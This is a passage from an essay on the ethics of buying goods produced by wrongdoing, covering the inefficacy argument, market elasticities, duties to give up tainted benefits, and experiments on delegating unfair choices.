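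## Whether refusing to buy makes a difference

On most accounts of complicity, a regular customer's blame depends partly on whether his purchases lead the seller to do more wrong. Many shoppers doubt that theirs do, and supporters of the Sugar Duties Act doubted that even Britain's purchases did. If they are right, a scrupled agent can buy freely without adding to the wrongs it refuses to commit itself.

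Philosophers have mostly discussed this question using the example of factory-farmed chicken. They usually assume that the birds suffer more than people gain by eating them, and ask whether buying one chicken causes any of that suffering. The same reasoning applies with little change to stolen timber and forced-labour cloth, though there is less evidence about those markets.

### The argument from inefficacy

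The case for buying has two premises and a conclusion:

1. One purchase more or less does not change how much the seller produces.
2. An act that changes nothing does no harm.
3. Therefore, buying does no harm.

*Consumer Choice and Collective Impact* (Nefsky 2018) makes the first premise plausible with an example. Tyson, an American meat company, produced an average of 40.9 million chickens a week in its 2013 fiscal year, and it would not change its plans because shops had sold one fewer, or twenty. Even a lifetime of abstaining may not make a difference. Someone who would have bought four chickens a month forgoes 2,880 over sixty years, but if the company reviews its sales every month, his abstaining lowers the sales in each review by at most four.

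The conclusion matters most to people whose rule is to minimise the wrong. Sarah Pugh could have accepted it and still refused slave-grown sugar, because her constraint applied to the purchase itself. The first premise cannot be true of every purchase. If everybody stopped buying chicken, the farms would close, so losing customers must at some point reduce production.

### Orders in lots of a thousand

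In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) uses this fact to reject the first premise. Like the shop in Lawford-Smith's T-shirt example, Kagan's butcher reorders in batches, buying another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. Most customers then make no difference, but each has a small chance of making a large one.

Nefsky, who rejects the argument, restates it on the scale of a factory farm. Suppose that for every 1,000 chickens by which sales fall short in a month, the managers produce 1,000 fewer the next month. If sales are exactly 2,000 short, they cut production by 2,000. Had one more customer bought a chicken, the shortfall would have been 1,999 and they would have cut only 1,000. One abstainer therefore saves 1,000 chickens if the shortfall is an exact multiple of 1,000, and otherwise saves none. If every shortfall is equally likely, the expected effect, which is the size of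 each possible effect multiplied by its probability, is:

1/1,000 × 1,000 chickens = 1 chicken

The size of the lot cancels out. The answer would still be one chicken with lots of 25 or 100,000, so a buyer does not need to know how the farm makes its decisions.

It also doesn't matter which customer comes last. Kagan's butcher places a new order after every 25 customers. If exactly 25 people buy chickens in a day, any one of them could have prevented the new order by staying away. If 67 people do, none of them could have changed anything, because even if the fiftieth had stayed away, the next customer would have taken his place.

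Kagan accepts an exception for buyers who know that their purchase will have no effect. A customer can be sure of this if he knows that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and that 66 other people will buy that day. A consequentialist then has no objection to his purchase, apart from the example it sets. Kagan thinks buyers hardly ever know this much.

### Buffers and waste

The lot size cancels out only if the chance of triggering an order is one divided by that size. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes a business where the chance is far lower. Richard prints cheap paper T-shirts at the start of each month and does not mind waste. For years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month and printed 20,000. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. One purchase could therefore lead to 5,000 extra shirts, but only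 if it raised that month's sales from 18,000 to 18,001.

Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so that about two thirds of months fall within 500 of the average. The chance of hitting the exact number is then about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of less than a ten-millionth of a shirt, whereas Kagan's reasoning would give one shirt. A bell curve probably makes sudden surges look rarer than they are, but no reasonable correction would bring the figure close to one.

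Budolfson thinks real supply chains are like this in the respect that matters. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date, which they sell to dog-food plants, and a single customer's decision may change only how much they sell this way. Cattle ranchers tend to raise as many animals as they can afford, and in bad times many feed the herd less. So even if one purchase changed the price of cattle by a cent, the number of cattle would hardly change.

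Nefsky adds that a company need not cut production by as much as its sales have fallen. It could advertise, look for new markets and cut only a little. It may also wait a long time before it reacts. If Tyson reacted only when sales were 5 percent short, the shortfall would have to reach about 8 million chickens in a month. An executive at a large agricultural company told her that gluten-free diets had shrunk the wheat market by about 5 percent, and that his company had not reduced production. Other growers may have cut back, however.

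Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, defends Kagan's conclusion against these objections. Buffers move thresholds further apart rather than removing them, so a purchase is less likely to reach one but will generally have a larger effect if it does. He also thinks Budolfson looks at too short a period. A rancher may keep the same herd this year, but lower profits leave him with less to spend next year, and some ranchers will turn to raising sheep for wool.

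Hedden's main point is that a shopper who knows only that buffers exist cannot tell whether the market is close to a threshold. In the T-shirt case, the customer knows how many shirts Richard sells, how many he prints and when he would print more. Hardly anybody knows this about chicken, and Hedden doubts that industry experts could say even roughly where the long-run thresholds are.

Hedden allows for one case in which general knowledge would be enough. If a seller arranged his business so that demand never came near a threshold, a customer who knew this could infer, without any figures, that his purchase had no effect. He thinks this is unlikely in an industry with many independent producers. It is easier to imagine with a single estate that every winter fells more wood than it expects to sell, then burns the rest. But an estate with few customers is also more likely to notice when one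 of them stops coming.

A purchase can have a noticeable expected effect even when the seller's orders respond very little to sales. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, discuss an imaginary restaurant chain that has ordered a million chickens every month for ten years. It would order 5,000 fewer only if monthly sales fell below 19.9 million sandwiches, which has never happened. They calculate that buying 20 sandwiches, or one chicken's worth, still has an expected effect of more than 0.08 chickens. Ten years is only 120 months, which leaves a real chance that sales will fall below that threshold next month. A century of unchanged orders would be much better evidence that the purchase has no effect.

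### How far output falls when a buyer abstains

Economists usually ask about the market as a whole instead of looking for thresholds. When a buyer abstains, the price falls slightly. Sellers respond by producing less, and other buyers respond by taking some of what he left. The outcome depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent:

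fall in output per unit refused = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose several estates sell 1,000 planks of stolen timber a year, with a supply elasticity of 1.5 and a demand elasticity of 0.5 (ignoring the minus sign). A boatbuilder who used to buy 10 planks stops. For each 1 percent fall in the price, the estates cut 15 fewer planks and the other customers buy about 5 more, so a fall of half a percent rebalances the market. Output falls by 7.5 planks, and the other customers buy 2.5 more. The formula gives the same result, since 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75.

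The agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk estimate that farms raise 0.76 more chickens for each extra chicken bought. Isaacs and colleagues apply this figure to a million extra purchases across the United States in an ordinary week. These would increase American consumption that week by about half a percent, and farms would raise about 760,000 more chickens.

They then work back from a million purchases to one. The effect of the million is the sum of the effects of adding each purchase in turn. If the total is 760,000, the average is 0.76, and others with more effect must balance any purchases with much less. A shopper who has no reason to think her purchase less effective than most should therefore expect it to have an effect of about 0.76. An employee who knows exactly how his shop places its orders might have such a reason.

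This is a better argument than Kagan's because it does not assume that farms match their orders to their sales. Budolfson can still reply that most purchases fall in a range where they do nothing, and that a few near the edge of that range account for the whole effect. But a buyer who does not know where the edge is cannot tell whether her purchase is one of those few. The figure of 0.76 is less certain, since it describes changes in total demand and nobody can observe the effect of one person stopping. But the inefficacy argument works only if the effect is close to zero, and a figure well below 0.76 could still matter. Hedden notes that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, an expected effect of 0.01 is enough to make the purchase wrong.

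The same formula can test replaceability, the claim that someone else would buy the goods anyway. The claim is completely true only if sellers produce the same amount at any price, or if other buyers will take any amount at the going price. In most markets it is partly true, as with the 2.5 planks.

It can be hard to tell how much difference refusing to buy makes. Absell's evidence on sugar suggests that Britain could buy much more from abroad in 1846 without raising the price much. Planters in Cuba and Brazil may have found it easy to grow more, or buyers on the Continent may have readily bought less when the price rose a little. The price in London would be much the same in both cases, but slavery would have grown only if the planters expanded. So the buyer's price alone is not enough to work out the harm a purchase does.

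In *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (2024), Marc Kaufmann, Peter Andre and Botond Kőszegi model consumers who care about the harm they actually cause. Such a consumer realises that if she buys less, the price will fall and others will buy more, so she cuts back less than she otherwise would. As a result, people buy too much of the harmful good even if each gives full weight to the harm. In their survey, most people cared about actual effects, but many did not foresee the effect on other buyers.

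Sellers use the same excuse, that if they do not do it, someone else will. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *The Morality of Markets* (2024) examines whether competition leads scrupulous suppliers to act on it. When customers can switch easily, a supplier with high standards loses more of them to less scrupulous rivals. But competition also reduces the profit on each customer, so the supplier loses less when one leaves. In their model these effects offset each other for profitable suppliers that care about consequences, so tougher competition does not lower their standards. It may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits. A firm with an absolute constraint is probably closer to these, since it cannot lower its standards a little to stay in business.

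### Complicity without making a difference

Katz (2023) argues in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* that a purchase can make someone complicit even if it makes no difference. He compares two shoppers. Aisha is thinking of buying a dress from Bob, a stallholder who tells her he owns the child slaves who make his dresses. Carla is looking at a similar dress in Big Box, a national chain that buys from factories using child slaves. Bob might notice if Aisha did not buy. Big Box expects to have unsold dresses and would learn nothing from Carla's refusal. If complicity required making a difference, Aisha could avoid it by buying slave-made dresses only from Big Box.

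Katz replies that complicity requires only a causal contribution. Suppose that 10,000 strangers each throw a rock at a man called Chen. All the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. No single thrower made a difference to whether he died, but it is hard to believe that none of them helped kill him. Katz supports this with a test from the philosophy of law, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is enough for the result. If a motion needs three votes and gets four, each of the four votes is a cause, because any three are enough to pass the motion and each vote is necessary to the sets of three that include it. Likewise, if Big Box needs 10,000 customers to keep selling the dresses and has a million, Carla can still be one of the causes.

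The comparison with the rocks has a weakness, because every rock hits Chen, while Carla's money may go no further than Big Box. Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, argues that if a purchase does not change producers' output, it does not raise their profits either, even if the shop earns slightly more. Carla would then be more like someone whose rock fell short. Katz could answer that Big Box does wrong by buying from the factories, and that Carla contributes to that wrong. The boatbuilder lacks Carla's excuse, since he pays the estate directly.

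Budolfson also objects that a general ban on complicity would rule out too much. Oil companies routinely violate people's rights, and almost everything in the shops was delivered by vehicles burning their fuel. He suggests asking how essential the harm is to what we consume. By that standard, buying planks is acceptable in general, but not buying them from an estate that could supply them only by robbing the village.

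Katz accepts that a tiny contribution gives Carla only a weak reason to refuse. If she can get an equally good dress made by well-treated workers at the same price, she ought to buy that one. If it costs three times as much and she is on a low income, buying from Big Box may be permissible. If she could reasonably afford the extra cost, he leans towards thinking she should pay it but is not sure. He therefore looks for other reasons against buying, including Carla's integrity and the disrespect she would show to the slaves.

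Disrespect alone cannot supply a reason not to buy. Nefsky imagines Ben, who cares a great deal about animals and orders chicken because he correctly believes that his order will not harm any of them. His order does not seem to express contempt for animals. Nefsky concludes that buying expresses disregard only if there is already another reason not to buy. Katz can cite Carla's causal contribution as that reason, but then the charge of disrespect depends on the weak reason it was supposed to strengthen.

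### Buyers too large to be negligible

A large buyer can know that its purchase will trigger an order. If a customer adds 4,000 T-shirts to Richard's usual 15,000 sales, Richard passes his threshold and prints 5,000 more the next month, so this customer cannot use Budolfson's example as an excuse. That large changes in demand affect production is also the least disputed claim in the debate about chicken.

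Replacement also becomes less important. The table below shows what happens if buyers of different sizes leave the earlier market for 1,000 stolen planks. It assumes that for each percentage point the price falls, the estates cut 15 fewer planks and the remaining customers buy half a percent more.

| Buyer who leaves | Fall in price | Fall in output | Extra planks others buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the market (10 planks) | 0.5 percent | 7.5 planks | 2.5 planks |
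| 40 percent (400 planks) | 22 percent | 333 planks | 67 planks |
| 80 percent (800 planks) | 50 percent | 750 planks | 50 planks |

Other customers replace a quarter of what the smallest buyer gives up, a sixth of what the middle one gives up and a sixteenth of what the largest gives up. The share falls because the larger the buyer, the fewer other customers there are. The exact figures are unreliable for such large price changes, but the share should still fall with the buyer's size as long as no new buyers arrive.

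New buyers did arrive when Britain kept out foreign sugar, since merchants could sell it in Prussia or Holland. The effect of refusing to buy depends on the buyer's share of everything the sellers can sell, in any market. A state may dominate its home market and still be a modest customer in the world market. For an agent with a sizeable share of the world economy, there is no larger market in which it would be a modest customer. A scrupled agent that keeps up with its rivals through trade will eventually have a share of that size.

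A large buyer cannot restore the excuse by dividing up its purchases. Nefsky's vegetarian could say that his 2,880 chickens never amounted to more than four in a month, but the large buyer's monthly purchases would still be large. Even if it buys through a hundred subsidiaries, each with 0.4 percent of the market, a board that decides for all of them can withdraw 40 percent of demand with a single decision. Unlike Kutz's airmen, that board cannot say that its decision makes no difference.

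Many independent agents can have a similar effect if they all follow the same advice. None of them controls the total, so each can still argue that its own share is small. A rule consequentialist cannot use that defense, because they judge the practice as a whole.

Small buyers often have the further excuse of ignorance. Kingston (2020), in *Shopping with a Conscience?*, points out that in 2014 Apple assembled the iPhone 6 from parts made by 785 suppliers in 31 countries. Shoppers cannot trace such a supply chain, and they may also be wrong about whether refusing to buy helps. Lower demand for minerals from the conflict areas of the Congo, for example, might increase the violence there. Kingston argues that ordinary consumers have at least as much moral reason to ignore where goods come from, and spend the time and money saved on tackling the wrongs directly, as to choose goods by their origin.

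A large buyer has less claim to this excuse because it can send inspectors and make access to records a condition of its contracts. It could still take Kingston's advice and spend what it saves on helping the victims, but then it would lose the savings it needs to keep up with its rivals.

A large buyer's refusal may also persuade others to refuse. Nefsky imagines that Beyoncé buys fair-trade coffee and thousands of fans copy her. Nefsky objects that influence cannot be the only reason to buy it, because most of the fans have no influence and their purchases would then be pointless. This objection is weaker when a state sets the example, because the states that follow it are large enough to affect production themselves.

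Even a large buyer makes no difference if supply does not respond to the price, because the formula then gives zero. A government that forces prisoners to work mainly to control them might continue even if it sold much less of what they made. An estate that has closed for good cannot fell any more trees, so a state could buy all its remaining stock without causing another theft there, though other estates might notice that stolen timber still sells.

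## Benefiting from a wrong one did not cause

Suppose a mill that used forced labour has shut down for good, and a clothing company buys its leftover cloth at half the usual price. The purchase cannot lead to any more forced labour. But the company saved money only because the mill wronged its workers, who are still unpaid. The saving is a tainted benefit, a gain that exists because someone else did wrong. If the company ought to give it up, usually to the victims, it has a duty of disgorgement. Buying the cloth would then not make the company more competitive, even if the purchase harmed nobody.

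### Condemning a wrong and keeping its fruits

Daniel Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), imagines an island where four people each farm a quarter of the land. Each needs 200 kilos of an edible root a year to live. A works all day and harvests 700 kilos, while B, C and D harvest 200 each. One year D secretly tries to divert an underground river to her own land, but she bungles it and the water goes to B's. B harvests 400 kilos, C and D harvest nothing, and D kills herself in despair. Someone has to give C 200 kilos, and neither A nor B has wronged her.

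If the duty to help C fell on whoever was most able, it would fall on A, who has 500 kilos to spare while B has only 200. Butt finds this hard to accept, since B's surplus comes from the act that ruined C. David Miller's theory assigns duties to help according to four kinds of connection with the person in need: having caused the problem, being morally to blame for it, being able to solve it, and belonging to the same community. Butt adds a fifth, benefiting from the problem.

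C would starve without help, so her case shows only who should help when somebody must. Butt also argues that beneficiaries can owe something to victims who are in no desperate need, because anyone who condemns an act for the harm it does should want the harm undone. Someone who could help undo it but declines because he benefits from it is inconsistent; as Butt puts it, "The refusal undermines the condemnation". Butt's *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'* (2014) gives the example of a man who tells a child that the local bully was wrong to steal his ball and throw it over the fence, and then refuses to give it back.

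This argument applies especially strongly to a scrupled agent, which condemns forced labour enough to forgo its advantages. Its rival may not condemn forced labour at all, but Butt thinks that any moral agent should, so on his view the rival has the same duty. An agent that forces people to work is unlikely to compensate them, however, so disgorgement is probably another scruple that only the scrupled agent will observe.

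### The innocent beneficiary

Many philosophers reply that an innocent beneficiary has done nothing to acquire a duty. Robert Fullinwider illustrated this with a man who comes home from holiday to find a new driveway. A neighbour had paid a crew in advance to repave his own drive, but an enemy of the neighbour had switched the instructions. Fullinwider thinks the man would be generous to pay for the work but has no obligation to.

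Butt answers that the example is persuasive mainly because of the size of the bill. Suppose the work cost £500, and the man would have paid £200 for it but not £500. Charging him £500 would make him a victim too, because he would be worse off than if the enemy had never acted, but charging him £200 would not. Butt therefore limits the duty to what the beneficiary gained, as the beneficiary values it. The wrongdoer should normally pay first, and the beneficiary owes nothing if the wrongdoer pays in full.

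A limit on the amount will not satisfy people who think that the man owes nothing. To test their view, Butt changes the driveway to a hedge and makes the benefit as clear as possible. A man writes to a gardener offering £1,000 to have his hedge clipped into the shape of a peacock, but forgets to post the letter. He comes home to find the hedge clipped as he wanted and gets the cash ready. Then his neighbour comes to the door. She had paid £1,000 for a peacock of her own, but an enemy switched the instructions, so his hedge was clipped instead of hers. Butt reports that audiences disagree sharply about whether the man must give her the money.

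He has two further arguments for those who still resist. One is that although the man did not choose to receive the peacock, he does choose to keep the money. The other is a comparison with rescue. Some libertarians hold that people acquire duties to help others only through their own voluntary acts, so a man beside a swimming pool would have no duty to lift out a drowning child, even if he would lose nothing by it. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy agreed that the child has no right to his help, but still called someone who would let it drown "a piece of moral slime". If a person can deserve that much blame without violating anyone's rights, a beneficiary may deserve blame for keeping the money even if no court should make him pay. David Hume objected to paying a contractor who had repaired his house without asking, because tradesmen could then repair any house in Edinburgh and bill the owner.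 That is a good reason not to impose a legal duty to pay, but it does not show that a beneficiary who knows he has gained may keep everything.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raises a different objection, summarised in Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*. If keeping a benefit undermines one's condemnation of an injustice, then a victim who declines repayment would seem to undermine her own condemnation. Victims would then have a duty to accept the money, which nobody believes. He finds the same fault in the other leading explanations of the duty to disgorge. One could answer that a debtor must offer to pay even though the creditor may forgive the debt. This seems right, but it bases the duty on the victim's claim, which she can waive, rather than on the beneficiary's attitude to the wrong.

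### Benefits that a buyer seeks out

The disagreement over the hedge matters less for trade, because a company chooses to buy its cloth. Even Fullinwider allowed that someone who knowingly and voluntarily benefits from a wrong may be "less than innocent" of it and could fairly bear some of the cost.

According to Lawford-Smith, Avia Pasternak holds that an innocent beneficiary should give up the benefit, but that a beneficiary may owe the victims more than she gained if she knows about the benefit, seeks it, wants it, or fails to avoid it when she could do so without undue burden. A company that buys cheap cloth to keep up with a rival usually does all four. There is also good reason not to extend Butt's limit to the company, since the limit protects people from ending up worse off through events they did not choose, and the company could have stayed out of the market.

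Barry and Wiens (2014) would ask less of beneficiaries. They think earlier writers neglected cases in which it is implausible that beneficiaries owe victims anything special. On their account, an innocent beneficiary has such a duty only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. A boatbuilder who keeps planks that still belong to the village plainly sustains its loss, and he could end it by handing them over. The company with the leftover cloth is a harder case. The workers cannot get back the months they lost, and the company is not what keeps them from being paid. On this account, it might therefore be able to keep its saving, provided it counts as innocent and never buys from a mill that is still running.

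Lawford-Smith also describes a proposal by Ole Koksvik and Gerhard Øverland to redistribute profit that depends on people's poverty among those people. If savings count as profit, the proposal covers what the company saves on cheap cloth, whatever the company's motives. It also covers workers who agreed to a bad job because they were poor, and it would make buying from sweatshops less profitable.

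### Cooperation, appropriation and the vaccine case

Catholic moral theologians distinguish formal from material cooperation in another person's wrong. In formal cooperation, the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, and this is always wrong. In material cooperation, he contributes without sharing the intention, and this can be permissible if what he does is not wrong in itself and he has a good enough reason. The reason must be stronger if the wrong is grave or his contribution is close to it. A foreman who wants the village's trees cut down cooperates formally with the estate. A carter who hauls whatever the estate loads on his cart cooperates materially, and he might be excused if he would otherwise lose his living.

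Both kinds of cooperation require a contribution, so neither fits a buyer who arrives after the wrong is over. Cathleen Kaveny's *Appropriation of Evil* (2000) proposes a separate category for such people, appropriation. A cooperator decides whether to do something that will contribute to another person's wrong, while an appropriator decides whether to use what the wrong has produced in her own plans. Kaveny calls appropriation the mirror image of cooperation, and applies the category to research on tissue from aborted fetuses and to goods made in sweatshops.

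Kaveny later argued in *America*, a Catholic magazine, that "cooperation with evil" is an inadequate category for deciding whether to shop at a big store that stocks some sweatshop goods. Cahill, Coleman and Fullam responded to her in the same magazine. *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered* keeps the category but tries to balance its tolerance of material cooperation with a duty to resist. The essay draws on womanist theologians, who start from the experience of Black women and call on Christians to take concrete steps to reduce suffering.

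Covid-19 vaccines gave the older category a public test. Researchers had developed or tested several of them with cell lines that descend from fetuses aborted decades earlier. In December 2020 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican office responsible for Catholic teaching, published a note permitting Catholics to take them. It classed their involvement in the abortions as material, passive and remote, and it attached conditions:

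- A vaccine without this ethical problem is not available to them.
- The danger is grave, such as a serious disease that would otherwise spread out of control.
- They do not approve of abortion, and using the vaccine does not imply that they do.

The Congregation also urged drug companies and governments to provide vaccines that did not raise the problem. It wanted vaccination to be voluntary, but asked people who refused for reasons of conscience to do all they could to avoid infecting others.

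"Remote" is an odd description of the connection, because someone vaccinated in 2021 could not have contributed at all to an abortion in the 1970s or 1980s. The third condition and the appeal for other vaccines make better sense as rules about appropriation, which concern what a person's use of the product expresses and whether people will come to rely on such products.

A company that bought the closed mill's cloth to make bandages in an epidemic, when there was no other cloth, could meet similar conditions. A company that buys to keep up with a rival normally could not, because it can usually get honest cloth at a higher price, and losing some of its market is not a grave danger in the way an epidemic is. The supply also differs, since the cells multiply in the laboratory and manufacturers do not need another abortion, whereas a working mill has to force people to weave the next season's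 cloth. An agent could plead grave danger if its rival's victory would be a catastrophe for everyone, but it would still have to show that no honest means could prevent that victory.

The Congregation did not ask people who met its conditions to give up the equivalent of what they had gained, and no payment could reach those it regards as the victims. Its conditions therefore limit when one may use the product of a wrong, while Butt's principle limits how much of the gain one may keep. An agent that accepted both could rarely buy and would keep little of the gain when it did.

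### What disgorgement costs a competitor

A simple example shows how much both sides can gain from such trade. A scrupled side has 60 workers and its rival has 40, and both want bundles of one tool and one bolt of cloth. A free worker makes one tool or one bolt a day, so the scrupled side makes 30 bundles a day. The rival makes tools at the same rate but gets three bolts a day from each person it forces to weave, so with 30 toolmakers and 10 weavers it also makes 30 bundles. If they trade two bolts for one tool, the scrupled side can make 60 tools, sell 20 of them for 40 bolts and have 40 bundles, while the rival has 35.

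The scrupled side has gained 10 bundles. If it owes all of them to the weavers, it returns to 30, just as the Sabbath waiting rule would take away whatever the boatbuilder saved. But the rival keeps the 5 bundles it gained, so the scrupled side ends up in a weaker position than if it had never traded.

| | Scrupled side | Rival | Scrupled side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses forced labour | 30 | 20 | 60 percent |
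| Forced labour, no trade | 30 | 30 | 50 percent |
| Trade, keeping the whole gain | 40 | 35 | 53 percent |
| Trade, giving up half the gain | 35 | 35 | 50 percent |
| Trade, giving up the whole gain | 30 | 35 | 46 percent |

At these prices, a scrupled side that trades to improve its share can afford to give up less than half of its gain. Trade in this example raises the number of forced weavers from 10 to 25, so the buyer would also be complicit and might owe more than its gain. Even if the rival would have made all the cloth anyway, having to give up the whole gain would defeat the plan.

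The buyer's best argument for keeping the gain is probably that its share is smaller than if the wrong had never happened. In the table, it would have held 60 percent of the bundles without any forced labour, and after trading it holds only 53 percent. If it values only its share, it is worse off, and Butt's limit seems to excuse it from paying. But Butt suggests that peoples and corporations can assess their benefits by material standards more easily than individuals can, and by those standards the buyer is 10 bundles richer. And if Pasternak is right, a buyer that sought the benefit cannot rely on the limit anyway.

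A buyer might owe only part of its gain because the victims' losses were smaller. For Butt the duty ends when the wrong no longer leaves the victims at a disadvantage, so:

amount owed = the smaller of the buyer's gain and the victims' uncompensated loss

The 40 bolts took about 13 days of forced weaving. If the weavers lost only what free workers would have earned in that time, their loss was worth about 7 bundles. The scrupled side would then keep 3 bundles but still hold slightly less than half of the total. Since the weavers also lost their freedom, 7 bundles is almost certainly too low.

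A beneficiary could also keep the gain for now and repay the victims after winning the contest. Butt holds that beneficiaries stay innocent only if they pay reasonably promptly. Someone who withholds compensation when nobody else will provide it wrongs the victims himself, and may end up owing more than he did at first. The delay would be easier to defend if the victims had agreed to it, since the gain would then resemble a loan. But forced weavers are seldom free to negotiate a loan, and they would never be repaid if the borrower lost the contest or if they died before it ended.

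### Victims who cannot be repaid

Sometimes nobody can find the victims, or they have died without heirs. Butt's principle requires people to give up a benefit only if doing so would lessen the effects of the wrong. A buyer could then keep more of its gain by choosing suppliers whose victims had disappeared, which would reward it for dealing with the sellers that had treated people worst.

Robert Goodin's account of disgorgement avoids this result. He holds that people should give up the benefits of historical wrongdoing, partly for the practical reason that disgorgement requires less information than other ways of responding to old wrongs. It can be partial, and it can be paid in money if the thing itself is gone. Where people cannot work out even what they gained, he thinks general redistributive taxation might be close enough. In the example, the scrupled side would owe its 10 bundles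 to someone even if no weaver could be found.

*The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice* asks who becomes entitled to the fruits of an injustice if the beneficiaries may not keep them. Critics of Butt's principle doubt that it matters whether the recipient suffered from the same wrong that produced the benefit. They would rather help whoever has had the worst luck. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* replies that beneficiaries may have an extra reason to help victims of that same wrong, because this defeats the wrongdoer's plan. If those victims are out of reach, helping other people in forced labour would come close to doing that. Lawford-Smith and Jeremy Dunham have argued that innocent beneficiaries of structural injustice can offset their advantage in many ways.

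An agent that had bought from the unscrupulous for decades might owe more than it could pay without collapsing. In *Settling Claims for Reparation*, Butt considers debts from past injustice so large that they seem to call for some settlement short of the ideal. An agent that planned from the start to run up such a debt and then settle for less would have a weak claim to this leniency.

The scrupled side's own strength is about the same whether the 10 bundles go to the weavers or to strangers. But the weavers have strong reason to oppose the rival that enslaved them. If they were free to use what they received, they and the scrupled side would together hold 40 bundles against the rival's 35, and disgorgement would not weaken their common cause. While the rival still controls them, however, it can confiscate the payment, in which case the scrupled side will have paid the rival twice for the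 same cloth.

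## How delegating wrongs affects people's scruples

The proposal to buy assumes that an agent can pay others for years to do something and still refuse to do it itself. Maimonides doubted this about the Sabbath, fearing that people who had others do their work would end up doing it themselves. Economists and psychologists have tested related claims in laboratory experiments, which record what people do when somebody else can act for them and how harshly others judge them for it. Most of these experiments last about an hour and involve small sums of money.

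### Letting an agent divide the money

Many of these experiments use a dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides money between himself and a recipient who has no say. Dictators often give something even though they don't have to. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) tested whether dictators still give when they can use an agent. In three experiments, people repeatedly either decided how much to share or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less from agents, often close to nothing.

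Clients did not have to tell agents to be stingy, because an agent who shared generously risked losing business to someone else the next time. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, attribute the result to a diffusion of responsibility, in which the client feels less responsible because he did not make the decision and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

In their own experiment, Bartling and Fischbacher looked more closely at who delegates. They recruited 920 students in Zurich for seven versions of a game with four players: a dictator, a deputy and two recipients. The group has 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40 in most versions. A fair split gives everyone 5 points, and an unfair split gives the dictator and the deputy 9 each and the recipients 1 each. In some versions the dictator can hand the choice to the deputy, who then has to make it.

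In the versions where recipients could not retaliate, 65 percent of dictators chose the unfair split when they had to decide themselves. When they could delegate, 66 percent chose the unfair split themselves and 17 percent delegated, while the share who chose the fair split themselves fell from 35 to 17 percent. Nearly all the deputies chose the unfair split, so 80 percent of groups ended up with it, up from 65 percent.

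We would expect this if some people who will not treat others unfairly are willing to let a deputy do it. But the 17 percent were only six people out of 35, and a difference of 15 points could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Because these people had no punishment to avoid, Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that they delegated to keep a good opinion of themselves.

### How much of the blame moves

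The share of dictators who delegated rose from 17 to 56 percent when there was punishment to avoid. In these versions, one recipient in each group could give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players. The table shows how many points recipients took, on average, after an unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the deputy |
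|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose it, though he could have delegated | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The dictator delegated and the deputy chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The dictator left it to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The deputy chose it, and the dictator could not have chosen it himself | 1.53 | 2.85 |

A dictator who delegated avoided more than two thirds of the punishment for an unfair split. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for being fair and 4.73 for being openly unfair.

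The option to delegate hardly changed how fair the outcomes were, however. Under the threat of punishment, 61 percent of groups got the fair split with that option and 63 percent without it, because 12 of the 20 deputies chose fairly. A dictator who delegated could therefore say that he had left the outcome open, which a company cannot say when it orders cloth from a mill it knows uses forced labour.

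In the bottom row of the table, the dictator's position is more like a scrupled agent's. He could choose the fair split or delegate, but he was not allowed to choose the unfair split himself. In this version 78 percent of dictators delegated, and nearly two thirds of their deputies chose the unfair split. Recipients directed about 35 percent of their punishment of the dictator and deputy at the dictator, compared with 25 percent when he could also have chosen the unfair split himself. They may have been more suspicious of delegation when it was the only way to get the larger share. But the increase in the dictator's own punishment was not statistically significant. The experimenters had also imposed the rule on him, and recipients might judge a dictator differently if he had adopted it as a matter of conscience.

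To explain the pattern, Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring a player's responsibility by how much his move raised the probability of the unfair split. Suppose that a proportion *d* of dictators delegate and a proportion *u* of deputies are then unfair. If the dictator can only be fair or delegate, the probability of an unfair split is *du* before anyone moves, *u* once he has delegated, and 1 once the deputy has chosen it. So:

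dictator's share of responsibility = (*u* − *du*) ÷ (1 − *du*)

With the actual figures, *d* is 0.78 and *u* is 0.64. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.64 when the dictator delegates, and to 1 when the deputy chooses. The dictator's share is then 0.14 ÷ 0.50, or about 29 percent, close to the 35 percent of the punishment he actually received. Across the versions, the measure predicted punishment better than theories in which people react only to unequal outcomes or to unkind intentions.

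If every deputy were certain to be unfair, *u* would be 1 and the dictator's share would rise to 100 percent. By this measure, a company that orders cloth from a mill certain to use forced labour bears all the responsibility, because the mill's later decision does not make the outcome any more likely.

Ordinary observers seem to be more lenient toward people who delegate a wrong. *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* reports an experiment in which delegation ruled out a fair outcome. Dictators who chose selfishly by delegating still earned more and were punished less than those who did so directly, while the intermediary, who could not have prevented the outcome, received more punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher's dictators also escaped some punishment by leaving the choice to a die, which cannot be responsible for anything. Observers' leniency toward a buyer is therefore poor evidence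 that the buyer is less to blame.

### Selling the decision

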